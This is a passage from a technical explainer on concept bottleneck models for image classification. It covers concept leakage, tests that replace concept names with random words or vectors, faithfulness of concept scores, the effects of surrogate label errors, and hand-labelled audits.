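A deleted cue can still affect the classifier through a correlated concept. Suppose "dog" and "fur" always have the same score, and each has a weight of 0.4 for "table". Deleting "dog" removes only half of the dog's influence. If these are the only positive weights, rescaling doubles the weight of "fur" to 0.8 and restores the full influence.

To check for this, collect images of the class with the cue and without it, such as tables with and without dogs, and compare their average class scores after the edit. For a linear class layer, the difference splits exactly into

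$$\sum_j w_{kj}\,\Delta c_j + r_k \cdot \Delta z$$

where $\Delta c_j$ is the difference in the average score of concept $j$, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the average embedding, and $r_k$ contains the residual weights, if the model has any. A large term in the sum identifies the concept that still carries the cue. The two sets of images should be as alike as possible in other respects, or the terms will also reflect differences in rooms and furniture. If someone retrains the class layer after the edit, the comparison has to be repeated, because retraining can move the cue to another concept, as it probably did on ImSitu.

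The last term measures how much of the cue returns through the residual path. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' ten scenarios, pruning with rescaling gained 9.3 points on the plain bottleneck but only 5.8 on the model with a residual. In the user study, the gains were 9.9 and 9.4 points, so a residual doesn't always interfere. If the term is large, the developer can drop the residual and accept the lower accuracy, or refit it on images where the cue and the class no longer occur together.

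An edit can also fail because the score doesn't measure the named concept. If the "dog" score actually responds to carpets, deleting it removes information about carpets from the classifier but leaves information about dogs. The class scores might still improve, and the developer would wrongly attribute the improvement to removing information about dogs. Before the edit, the developer should label a few dozen new images for the concept, including dogs without carpets and carpets without dogs, and check that the score is higher for images with dogs, regardless of carpets.

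## Testing whether the prediction depends on the words

Reading or editing a concept's weight is useful only if the prediction depends on what the concept's name means. A developer can check this for a whole list of concepts by replacing the words with unrelated ones and retraining the model. If accuracy hardly changes, the original model's accuracy is not evidence that it used the meanings of the words.

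### The replacement test

Tapli and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet100 with the Roman law terms from their entropy experiments and with 2,500 random strings, such as "gsankm". With either list, a bottleneck with linear layers classified more than 85% of the images correctly, where guessing would get 1%. With relevant concepts from GPT-3, the same bottleneck reached 88.0%, or 90.4% with distillation. A linear probe reached 91.3%.

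The models given meaningless word lists also produce explanations in the usual format. One lists "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle" as the leading concepts. Nobody would believe this explanation, but a list of plausible words would look convincing even if the model's predictions depended just as little on what the words mean.

Earlier studies had found similar effects. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced concepts with random words and got similar accuracy, according to De Santis and colleagues. *Waffling Around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP's zero-shot classifier, where adding a language model's descriptions to the class names can raise accuracy. Its method, WaffleCLIP, added random words or characters instead and achieved comparable gains. Unlike a bottleneck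 with random strings, WaffleCLIP keeps the class name in every phrase, so it tests whether the descriptions add anything to the name.

### Two linear layers make one

The cause of Tapli's result is simple algebra. Suppose an embedding $z$ has two entries and the list consists of "gsankm" and "qkfns". The scoring layer computes $z_1 + z_2$ for the first string and $z_1 - z_2$ for the second. The class layer then adds the two scores for class A, and takes half their difference for class B. Multiplying the two layers gives

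$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right is an ordinary linear probe. For the embedding $(3, 1)$, the strings score 4 and 2, so class A gets $4 + 2 = 6$ and class B gets $2 - 1 = 1$. The probe computes the same class scores directly from the embedding, as $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ and $1 \cdot 1 = 1$.

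Such a class layer exists for any probe $V$ and any invertible scoring matrix $C$. Setting the class layer to $W = VC^{-1}$ gives $WC = V$. Suppose a different list scores the same embedding as $z_1$ and $z_1 + z_2$. The class layer then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the class scores are again 6 and 1. But the explanation for class A has changed. With the first list, the two strings contributed 4 and 2, and now one string contributes all 6. The predictions are identical for every image, while the explanations depend on an arbitrary choice of list.

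Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer in such a model is mathematically redundant. This holds only if the concept list is long and the class layer is free to use all of it. Their list was long enough, since its 2,500 strings outnumber the 2,048 entries in their backbone's embeddings.

### Random directions instead of words

The strings in Tapli's test still pass through a text encoder, which might extract some meaning from them. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) left out language altogether. They drew the entries of each concept vector from a normal distribution, scaled the vector to length 1 and froze it. They then trained only a linear class layer.

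On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared these results with bottlenecks built from Broden's labelled images, from CLIP's scores and from an object detector's labels, using several sources of concepts. The named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random vectors. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, on birds and on a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes.

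They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's embeddings from the random scores. Its error fell as the number of vectors grew, which means the scores retained more of the embedding. This retained information explains the accuracy without reference to concepts.

A list of scores can be shorter than the embedding and still preserve everything in it. Suppose every embedding has the form $(x, y, x + y)$, so that its three entries depend on only two numbers. Take the arbitrary directions $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. In general, the scores on these directions are $3x + 2y$ and $-x$. The embedding $(3, 1, 4)$ scores $3 + 8 = 11$ on the first and $1 - 4 = -3$ on the second. From these two scores we can solve for $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, which gives us all three entries.

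Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the embeddings lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ random directions are almost certain to determine every embedding exactly. For embeddings on a curved surface, they use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that random directions can approximately preserve distances. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to $m$, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in the embedding. There is evidence that real networks' embeddings lie near such low-dimensional surfaces, although this may not be true of every network.

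These results don't prove that the predictions of models with named concepts are independent of the names. A bottleneck could score every concept perfectly and still be no more accurate than one with random vectors, so comparing their accuracy can't show which one measures concepts.

### Leakage and its measures

With a nonsense string, any class information that reaches the class layer is leakage, since the string names no visual property. With a real concept, we have to separate the concept's own information from leakage. Suppose a dataset has four equally common species. Crows and blackbirds have black wings, while gulls and swans don't. A model scores "black wings" at 2.0 for crows, 1.4 for blackbirds and −1.5 for the other two. The score always has the right sign, but it also distinguishes crows from blackbirds, which black wings alone can't do.

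Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, linked it to incomplete concept lists. If the listed concepts don't fully determine the class, scores that carry extra information make the prediction more accurate, so training on the class labels favours them.

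*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* locates the fault in the training objective itself. The usual concept loss requires that a person could read the concept off its score. It doesn't penalise the score for containing anything else, and in the extreme case one score could encode the entire image. To be a real bottleneck, a score $\hat c_j$ would have to satisfy

$$I(\hat c_j; x \mid c_j) = 0$$

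where $x$ is the image and $c_j$ the true concept value. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that for someone who already knows whether the wings are black, the score reveals nothing more about the image. In the example, the score separates two equally likely species whenever the wings are black. That is one bit for half of the images, so the score leaks half a bit on average.

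Several papers from 2025 turn this idea into measurements, including work by Parisini and colleagues and by Makonnen and colleagues. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two such measures. Concept-task leakage compares what the predicted score and the true concept reveal about the class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat c_j; y) - I(c_j; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

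$H(y)$ is the entropy of the class, which is 2 bits for four equally common species. The true concept gives 1 bit of information about the species and the score gives 1.5 bits, so the leakage is $0.5/2 = 0.25$. Inter-concept leakage is defined the same way, but it measures how much more information two scores give about each other than the two true concepts do.

Moreau and colleagues applied both measures to a model that classifies news articles from their picture and abstract. Poorly detected concepts leaked more information about the class than well-detected ones, and concepts that leaked information about the class also tended to leak information about each other. They then added a smooth version of the first measure to the training loss so that training reduces leakage directly.

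Both measures have a serious gap because they compare only the amount of information, not its content. Suppose the score for "black wings" is high for crows and gulls and low for blackbirds and swans. The score is wrong for half of the species, but it carries 1 bit of information about the species, exactly as much as the true concept, so its concept-task leakage is zero. The measures also require true concept values. Moreau's team used similarities from CLIP and a text encoder instead, so any class information already in those similarities counts as part of the concept.

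Schmalwasser and colleagues found a related conflict on their synthetic shapes when they measured leakage with a method by Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025). A model with no concept errors had a leakage of 0.56. A model trained on very different-looking pictures had a concept error of 0.49 but a lower leakage of 0.41. A measure by Makonnen and colleagues reversed the order, with 0.0040 for the first model and 0.0048 for the second. So developers can't rely on low leakage instead of checking concept accuracy, and different leakage measures may rank the same models differently.

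### Fewer concepts per decision

Limiting how many concepts a class can use is one way to reduce leakage. Srivastava and colleagues do this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. In the earlier fruit example, lemon has two non-zero weights and orange has three, so NEC is 2.5.

The limit makes it harder to rebuild a probe from meaningless scores. With five non-zero weights, a class's effective weight vector must be a combination of five concept vectors. In a space with 512 dimensions, five random directions capture on average $5/512$, or about 1%, of the squared length of a given weight vector. But training selects the five most useful concepts from the whole list, and a longer list has more to select from, so random lists become stronger baselines as they grow, even at the same NEC.

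A fixed NEC also restricts the total vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15 different concepts. De Santis and colleagues use the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which avoids this restriction because it counts only the concepts that make up 95% of the absolute contributions to each decision.

In the fruit photograph, the absolute contributions to lemon are 1.6 and 0.2. Yellow skin alone makes up 89% of the total, so reaching 95% takes both concepts. The contributions to orange are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and reaching 95% takes all three. If 80% were enough, lemon would need one concept and orange two. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues' model used 47 concepts and had an accuracy of 72.8% at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 concepts and 69.4% at an NEC of 5.

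They also tested whether such limits prevent leakage. They replaced the bird concepts with phrases like "bird pizza", which combine "bird" with a random dictionary word. The prefix made the automatic annotators more likely to find the phrase in at least some pictures. They then retrained Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM with these phrases. It came close to the 76.7% accuracy of the network without a bottleneck, using an average of only 1.5 concepts per decision.

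The limit failed because VLG-CBM runs its detector for a concept only on images of the classes whose lists contain it. If "bird pizza" is only on the crow's list, every image labelled positive for it shows a crow. Learning the phrase is then almost the same as learning to recognise crows, so one such concept per class is enough to predict the class.

This changes how we should read the lead of up to 51 percentage points that Srivastava and colleagues report for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5. Some VLG-CBM concepts may have detected a class rather than the concept they were named for, while rival models had to combine several concepts to identify a class. That would make the comparison unfair even at equal sparsity.

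When De Santis's team had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random phrases, and real phrases did slightly better at low NCC. The team's own model, which discovers its concepts in the backbone, was more accurate than its random counterpart at three to five concepts per decision, but the two were similarly accurate from about ten concepts upwards. Random words still did far better than guessing at low NCC, so the team concludes that sparsity limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

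### Binary scores and a penalty on extra information

Havasi and colleagues proposed passing only yes-or-no concept predictions to the class layer. In the four-species example, the scores of 2.0 and 1.4 both become "yes", so the model can no longer use their difference to separate crows from blackbirds. The class layer should also train on these binary values, because one fitted to continuous scores can lose much of its accuracy when the scores are rounded, as Skirzyński and colleagues saw with corrections.

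Even when each score is rounded to yes or no, a long list of scores can still carry information that doesn't depend on the words. Seven yes-or-no answers have $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations, enough to give each of 100 classes its own code. Rounded scores even preserve the arrangement of the embeddings when the directions are random. Suppose each score is "yes" on one side of a random flat boundary through the origin and "no" on the other. Two embeddings at an angle $\theta$ then get different answers for a share $\theta/180°$ of the boundaries. With 2,500 boundaries, images whose embeddings are 60° apart differ in about 833 answers, and images 30° apart differ in about 417. A class layer can therefore still use the similarity between images, although none of the answers means anything.

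Binary scores also can't remove class information from the labels. If a detector marks "bird pizza" as present only in images of crows, a yes-or-no score that predicts this label perfectly still detects crows.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps continuous scores but penalizes extra information in them. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so crows and blackbirds have the same target for "black wings". These targets also give users natural values to enter in an intervention, instead of percentiles.

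But the penalty is only as good as the concept labels. For a concept with continuous values, the target is 3 times the label. If that label is a CLIP similarity that differs systematically between crows and blackbirds, the penalty trains the model to reproduce the difference. A CLIP-based bottleneck would first need reliable labels that don't depend on the class.

### A non-linear concept encoder

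Tapli and colleagues instead rely on the ReLU in their concept encoder to keep the layers from multiplying into a single matrix. The table shows how much the ReLU reduces performance on ImageNet100 with relevant concepts.

| Concept encoder | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

When random strings replaced the relevant concepts, the linear model stayed about as accurate, but the non-linear model lost about 25 points. The non-linear model's accuracy also varied more between the ten training runs. It is therefore much more sensitive to the list of concepts, as Tapli's team wanted.

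However, the drop starts from about 85.5%, so accuracy with random strings was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Much of the class information evidently still passes through scores for meaningless strings. The lists also differed in length, with 4,751 relevant concepts and 2,500 random strings, and longer lists tend to carry more information whatever they contain. Without a test using 4,751 random strings, we can't tell how much of the 25-point drop is due to the meaning of the words.

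Tapli and colleagues write that the ReLU ensures the model can't bypass its concepts. Two facts argue against such a guarantee. A network with a ReLU can still compute a linear function, because every number $a$ satisfies

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$$

For $a = 3$ the right-hand side is $3 - 0$, and for $a = -2$ it is $0 - 2$. With enough hidden units, the encoder could pass on the whole embedding and the model would again act as a linear probe, though training may not arrive at this solution.

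Information about the image can also reach the class layer through the training targets. The encoder learns to predict the similarity between an image and each string, as computed by the vision-language model SAIL. Each similarity is a dot product with SAIL's image embedding, so if the list has at least as many strings with linearly independent embeddings as the image embedding has entries, the similarities determine the image embedding completely. An encoder that matched its targets perfectly would give the class layer all the information in SAIL's image embedding, and the class layer could act as a linear probe on it. The better the encoder learns nonsense targets, the more accurate the nonsense model can become. The drop in accuracy may therefore partly reflect how poorly this small network fits the targets.

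Schmalwasser and colleagues support this with a proof that adding an invertible function such as tanh after random projections doesn't destroy any information. The class layer then has to undo the function, which a linear layer can't do exactly but a more flexible one can. Tapli and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need to check their distilled models for leakage. The evidence so far suggests that the non-linear encoder reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

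### Running the test

A developer can test a new bottleneck without any concept labels:

1. Swap the list. Replace every concept with a random word or string and repeat the whole process, including automatic labelling and the training of both layers. Filters may delete many of the random entries, so add more until both final lists have the same length. If the method assigns concepts to classes, keep the same assignments, because they may be the source of the leakage.
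2. Shrink it. Repeat the comparison with shorter lists and with fewer concepts per decision, for example 30, 10, 5 and 3.
3. Compare at equal size. At each setting, train several models with different random lists and compare the real list with their average and spread. Use the same backbone and the same NCC throughout. A set of frozen random vectors is a cheap additional control, since only the class layer needs training.

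If the model is no more accurate with the real list than with the random ones, its accuracy is no evidence that the names matter. If it is clearly more accurate, the real phrases contribute something, but this doesn't show that each name is right. Swapping the labels "red belly" and "blue back" on a finished model, for example, would not change its accuracy.

The results also help to choose how many concepts each decision should use. On the bird images in De Santis and colleagues' experiment, five concepts per decision gave 73.7% accuracy, three percentage points below the network without a bottleneck but still more accurate than using random words. Allowing ten or more concepts could recover some of the lost accuracy, but the named concepts would then no longer beat random words.

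## Testing whether each concept score tracks its concept

A bottleneck can depend on its concept scores even if those scores are misnamed. If the neuron called "leg colour" responds to the bird's back, the class layer can use it just as well, but a reader will draw the wrong conclusion and a correction may do harm. A comparison with random words can't identify which names are wrong, so a developer has to check each score against what the images show.

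### Heat maps of concept neurons

The 2020 bottleneck models learned their concepts from human labels, so we might expect the concept names to be reliable. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by drawing heat maps of the pixels that most affect each concept score. One of their three methods, integrated gradients, gradually changes random noise into the photograph and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the score along the way. A concept such as "wing pattern" has separate neurons for solid, spotted and striped, so they also averaged these neurons' maps.

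The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Both jointly and independently trained models had this problem, even on photographs where they predicted the concept correctly. A concept score can therefore be right for reasons unrelated to the named part.

The labels probably explain much of this, since the majority vote gave every bird of a species the same attributes. The x-ray labels describe individual knees, but the paper only shows heat maps for birds. Its evidence is too narrow to support its claim that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

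Heat maps are also an imperfect test. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heat-map methods may be unsuitable for bottleneck models. They also judged a few example photographs by eye and did not measure how much the maps overlap with the named parts. Even a correctly placed map would show only which part of the image influenced the score.

In their x-ray experiment, which doesn't depend on heat maps, they reduced the bottleneck to one of the ten concepts and compared predictions made from the model's score for that concept with predictions made from its true value. With the true value, the error in the arthritis grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. With a jointly trained score, it was 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. A single jointly trained score evidently carried far more information about the grade than the concept's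 true value does. Independently trained scores gave errors between 0.58 and 0.79, about the same as the true values.

### A definition of faithfulness

Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness for the scoring layer alone, without reference to the class layer. The scoring layer $\pi_\theta$ turns an embedding $z$ into concept scores. It is faithful if its weights $\theta$ make the expected loss

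$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\big[L(\pi_\theta(z), c)\big]$$

as small as possible. Here $c$ contains the true concept values of image $x$, and $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. The average runs over the kind of images that the classifier is meant for. Class labels don't appear in the formula, so high class accuracy doesn't count as evidence.

This definition requires the best scores that the frozen backbone allows, which may still be poor. If the backbone has discarded the information about a concept, even perfect labels can't recover it. For example, the detectors that Skirzyński and colleagues trained for their robots learned from correct labels but still failed on knees. A developer therefore needs to know how accurate each concept's score is, as well as whether training reached the minimum.

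Bottlenecks without concept labels for the task can fall short of this minimum if the concept examples come from a different kind of image, or if a vision-language model systematically mislabelled the task's own images.

### Concept examples from another domain

A vector for "beak" learned from Broden's everyday photographs may not work on close-up photographs of birds, although the word means the same in both. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe the risk with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

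$$E_{\text{task}} \le E_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2} d + \Omega + \lambda$$

$E_{\text{task}}$ and $E_{\text{aux}}$ are the average absolute concept errors on the task's images and on the example images. The term $d$ measures how much the two sets of embeddings differ, and $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of examples. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single scoring layer could have on both sets of images. Schmalwasser's team treat it as negligible because they assume the concept means the same thing in both.

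To estimate $d$, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and set $d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate. If the classifier can only guess, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0. If it is wrong on 10% of the images, $d$ is 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. The error for a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1 anyway, so such a bound does little to narrow down the actual error.

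The estimate is more useful for ranking sets of examples, and it requires no concept labels from the task. Its correlation with the actual increase in concept error was above 0.9 on synthetic images and above 0.85 between Broden and the bird photographs.

Two details of the bird experiment probably made the errors larger. The researchers matched the birds' "upperparts" with Broden's "body", which isn't the same concept. They also took images with the concept from one dataset and images without it from the other, to imitate a developer who has no concept labels for the task. A separator trained on these images can succeed by recognising the dataset rather than the concept. A developer can reduce this risk by taking both groups from the same source.

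### Random and systematic label errors

Surrogate labels avoid this shift because the scoring layer trains on the task's own images. But the labels contain mistakes, and some kinds matter much more than others.

Let $c_j$ be the true value of concept $j$, $\tilde c_j$ its surrogate label and $\hat c_j$ the model's score. For a linear scoring layer with a standard loss, the gradient for the weight between embedding entry $z_i$ and concept $j$ is proportional to the average of (score − label) · $z_i$. Training on surrogate labels ends when this average is zero:

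$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_j - \tilde c_j)\, z_i\big] = 0$$

Now keep the trained weights and replace the surrogate labels with the true ones. The gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_j - c_j)\, z_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_j - \tilde c_j)\, z_i\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_j - c_j)\, z_i\big]$$

The first term on the right is zero because training has finished. The weights are therefore also the best ones for the true labels exactly when

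$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_j - c_j)\, z_i\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j$$

The product of the labelling error and any entry of the embedding must average to zero. This happens if there are no errors, or if the errors are unrelated to what the backbone represents.

Suppose 10% of the images show a boat on water, 20% show water without a boat, and the rest show neither. A vision-language model labels every image that contains water as "boat". If one embedding entry is 1 for images with water and 0 for the rest, the average in the condition is $0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.2$. More training images won't change this average, and the neuron called "boat" will learn to detect water.

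If a label is a similarity score that is too high or too low at random, the errors cancel out over many images. Schmalwasser and colleagues also count randomly flipped yes-or-no labels as noise that satisfies the condition. Strictly, such flips don't satisfy it, because they can only lower the label of an image with the concept and raise the label of an image without it. With 25% of labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The scores become less extreme, but a cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two groups.

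The researchers turn the condition into two measurements for each concept. One is the average size of the labelling error, and the other is the absolute correlation between the errors and each embedding entry. They expect the concept's score to be unfaithful when both are high. Both measurements require true concept labels for at least some images.

### Coloured shapes and a fixed rule

The synthetic dataset Elements has true labels for every object's shape, colour and texture. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small backbone on images with several objects, froze it, and built bottlenecks that sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They then computed the class from the same concept scores in two ways, using either an ordinary class layer trained on the scores or a fixed rule that is correct for the true concepts and can't adapt to mistakes in the scores.

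In the first four rows of the table, the concept vectors come from correctly labelled examples of different kinds. In the last four, the scoring layer learned from labels on the task's own images. The second column gives concept accuracy on the training examples or labels, and the third gives accuracy against the task's true concepts.

| Examples or labels | Concepts, training | Concepts, task | Learned class layer | Fixed rule |
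|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
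| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned class layers were at least 99% accurate in every row, so you can't tell from their accuracy that anything is wrong. With the fixed rule, accuracy fell to 21% for the abstract patterns and to 4% for Grounding DINO, where guessing would get 2.8%.

A developer who tests concept vectors only on more examples from the same source would also miss the problem, because the vectors learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on similar patterns.

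Agreement with surrogate labels is just as misleading. Predictions from the model trained on noisy labels matched those labels only 75% of the time but matched the true concepts 98% of the time. The DINOv3 model's predictions matched its labels 85% of the time but matched the true concepts only 58% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues' last filter relies on this kind of agreement.

As with the bird attributes, concept accuracy can mislead when most concepts are absent. If there were four shapes, three colours and three textures, every object would have three of the ten concepts, and always answering "absent" would be 70% accurate. Schmalwasser's team observed that Grounding DINO rarely detected most of the concepts. This is probably why its model was 85% accurate on concepts but nearly useless under the fixed rule, since identifying the class requires the right shape, colour and texture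 together.

The second row shows the opposite case, with only 70% concept accuracy but 99% accuracy under the fixed rule. Its concept vectors pointed in almost the same direction as vectors learned from the task's images (average cosine similarity 0.97). The scores probably ranked the images correctly, but the cut-off for "present" was wrong for images with a single object.

However, a vector with a low cosine similarity can still give accurate scores. For the model with noisy labels, the similarity was only 0.02, but the scores were almost always right. Different vectors can give the same scores if the embeddings vary in only a few directions. For example, if the second entry of every embedding is zero, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 50)$ give identical scores, but their cosine similarity is 0.02.

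The correlation measure didn't identify the best labelling model either. Its average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, where lower should be better, but these values are very close. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, although it did by far the worst under the fixed rule. The correlations can help show that errors are systematic, but they aren't enough on their own for choosing between labelling models.

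These images are geometric shapes on white backgrounds, which look very different from the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on, so the 4% doesn't indicate how well it would do on photographs of birds. The experiment does show that a learned class layer can be almost perfect even when the concept scores are badly wrong.

### Evidence from photographs

CLIP's scores match the annotated bird attributes poorly, as the bottleneck with 24% concept accuracy showed. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that, across 50 bird attributes, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the backbone's activations. When they instead flipped 40% of the labels at random, significant correlations were no more common than expected by chance.

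The annotators may have made some of these errors. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020. They found the bird dataset in 72 of the papers, and they list noisy annotations, missing annotations and subjective concepts among the dataset's problems. A concept whose scores match the bird labels poorly is therefore worth inspecting, but the mismatch doesn't prove that CLIP's scores are wrong.

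*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with those of vision-language models on three datasets. It tested the bottleneck designs of Yang, Oikarinen and Srivastava, all with the human annotators' concept lists, so that poor lists couldn't explain poor scores. The models' labels can differ considerably from human ones, depending on the task. Many bottlenecks predicted the right class from poor concept scores, and class accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

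Their main measure, the AUC (area under the ROC curve), avoids the problem with mostly absent concepts. It is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Suppose three images with a red belly score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and two images without one score 0.5 and −1.0. The image with the concept scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Always answering "absent" gives every image the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The AUC also needs no cut-off, which suits CLIP's similarities.

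Debole and colleagues also measure whether a score is specific to one concept. They train a model to predict all $k$ true concepts from the learned scores and record how much score $i$ contributes to predicting concept $j$, as a share $P_{ij}$ of its total contribution. The score's disentanglement is then

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij}$$

With four concepts, $D_i$ is 1 if the score helps predict only one of them, 0.5 if it helps equally with two, and 0 if it helps equally with all four. But $D_i$ doesn't depend on the score's name, so a score called "fringe" that predicts only hair colour still gets 1. A developer therefore needs the AUC as well.

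CLIP also has trouble distinguishing the parts of an object. In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) divided objects into parts and directed CLIP to each part, for example with a red circle. They then looked for the closest of several thousand descriptions, such as "a long snout". Many different parts received the same description, so they added a matching step that increases variety. This makes the list of parts more informative, but a description may have been chosen partly because of the matching step and not only because of its CLIP similarity to the part.

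On the synthetic shapes, replacing CLIP's labels with those of DINOv3, a 2025 model, raised accuracy under the fixed rule from 54% to 78%. Concept accuracy rose only from 56% to 58%, and the errors were as systematic as before. A developer can also ask a multimodal language model whether a concept is present and use the probability of "yes" as the label. This gives a scale with a natural 0 and 1, but Schmalwasser and colleagues describe the method without testing it.

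Even with a higher average, each concept still needs to be checked, because the remaining errors may be in the concept that matters most, as they were when the language model got the robots' knees wrong.

### What human raters can confirm

Oikarinen and colleagues asked online workers to judge all 4,505 concept neurons of their ImageNet model. For each neuron, three workers saw the ten validation images with the highest scores and rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name described them. For comparison, the researchers also collected ratings for the 2,048 neurons in the backbone's second-to-last layer, which they had named automatically using CLIP.

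| Neurons | Average rating | "Agree" or "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Concept neurons | 3.91 | 76.4% |
| Backbone neurons | 3.65 | 65.2% |

Four of the paper's authors repeated the task on 100 neurons from each model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their average ratings were lower, at 3.66 and 3.30, but they also rated the concept neurons higher, so the difference is probably real, though modest. Even when neurons had no training on concepts, raters agreed with their automatically assigned names almost two thirds of the time.

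The study tests only the highest-scoring images. If the top ten images for "a steering wheel" all show steering wheels, raters will agree with the name, even if the neuron misses most other steering wheels. Raters also can't tell whether the neuron responds to the wheel or to car interiors in general. For that, they would need its scores on car interiors without a visible steering wheel and on steering wheels outside cars.

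In a second task, workers compared explanations of 350 correctly classified images. Each explanation listed the five concepts or neurons that contributed most to the prediction. About 64% of the ratings favoured the concept bottleneck over the ordinary ResNet-50. This rose to 74% when the researchers removed workers who gave inconsistent answers.

The workers gave similar ratings whether the bottleneck's class layer was sparse or dense. The top five concepts often account for 60–70% of the decision in the sparse model but only a few per cent in the dense one, and the workers couldn't see this. Their most common reason for preferring an explanation was that it was more relevant to the image. People can thus confirm that the listed concepts fit the image, but they can't tell from the list how much of the prediction it explains.

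### An audit with hand labels

A developer can check a finished model's concepts against a small set of hand-labelled images. Labelling 100 images for 30 concepts takes 3,000 yes-or-no judgements. Labelling them for the ImageNet model's 4,505 concepts would take over 450,000, so with a long list it makes sense to start with the concepts that contribute most to the predictions.

1. Choose the images. Draw new images from the setting where the classifier will be used, not from the source of the concept examples. For a rare concept, add images that are likely to show it, for instance from suitable classes. Choosing them by their concept score would hide the images that the model misses.
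2. Label them by hand. Hide the model's scores and, where possible, the class from the people who label the images, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Have two people label some of the same images. If they often disagree, the concept is too vague to test.
3. Measure each concept separately. Compute its AUC, and if users will see yes-or-no answers, also the accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it. With 50 images, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.
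4. Repeat the comparison within a class. If males of a species have a red belly and females don't, the score for "red belly" should separate them. A score that differs only between species may be detecting the species.
5. Look for concepts that err together. Suppose the model is wrong about "sky" on 20 of 100 images and about "clouds" on 20. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be wrong on about $20 \cdot 20 / 100 = 4$ images. If both are wrong on 15, look for something these images share, such as water or haze.
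6. Apply a fixed rule if one exists. For birds, it could come from a field guide's table of attributes. If a learned class layer does much better than the rule on the same scores, it may be compensating for wrong scores or using leaked information.

Correlating the errors with every entry of the embedding, as in the experiments above, works less well on a small sample. With 100 images, unrelated quantities have an average absolute correlation of about 0.08 by chance, which is more than half the values measured for the three labelling models.

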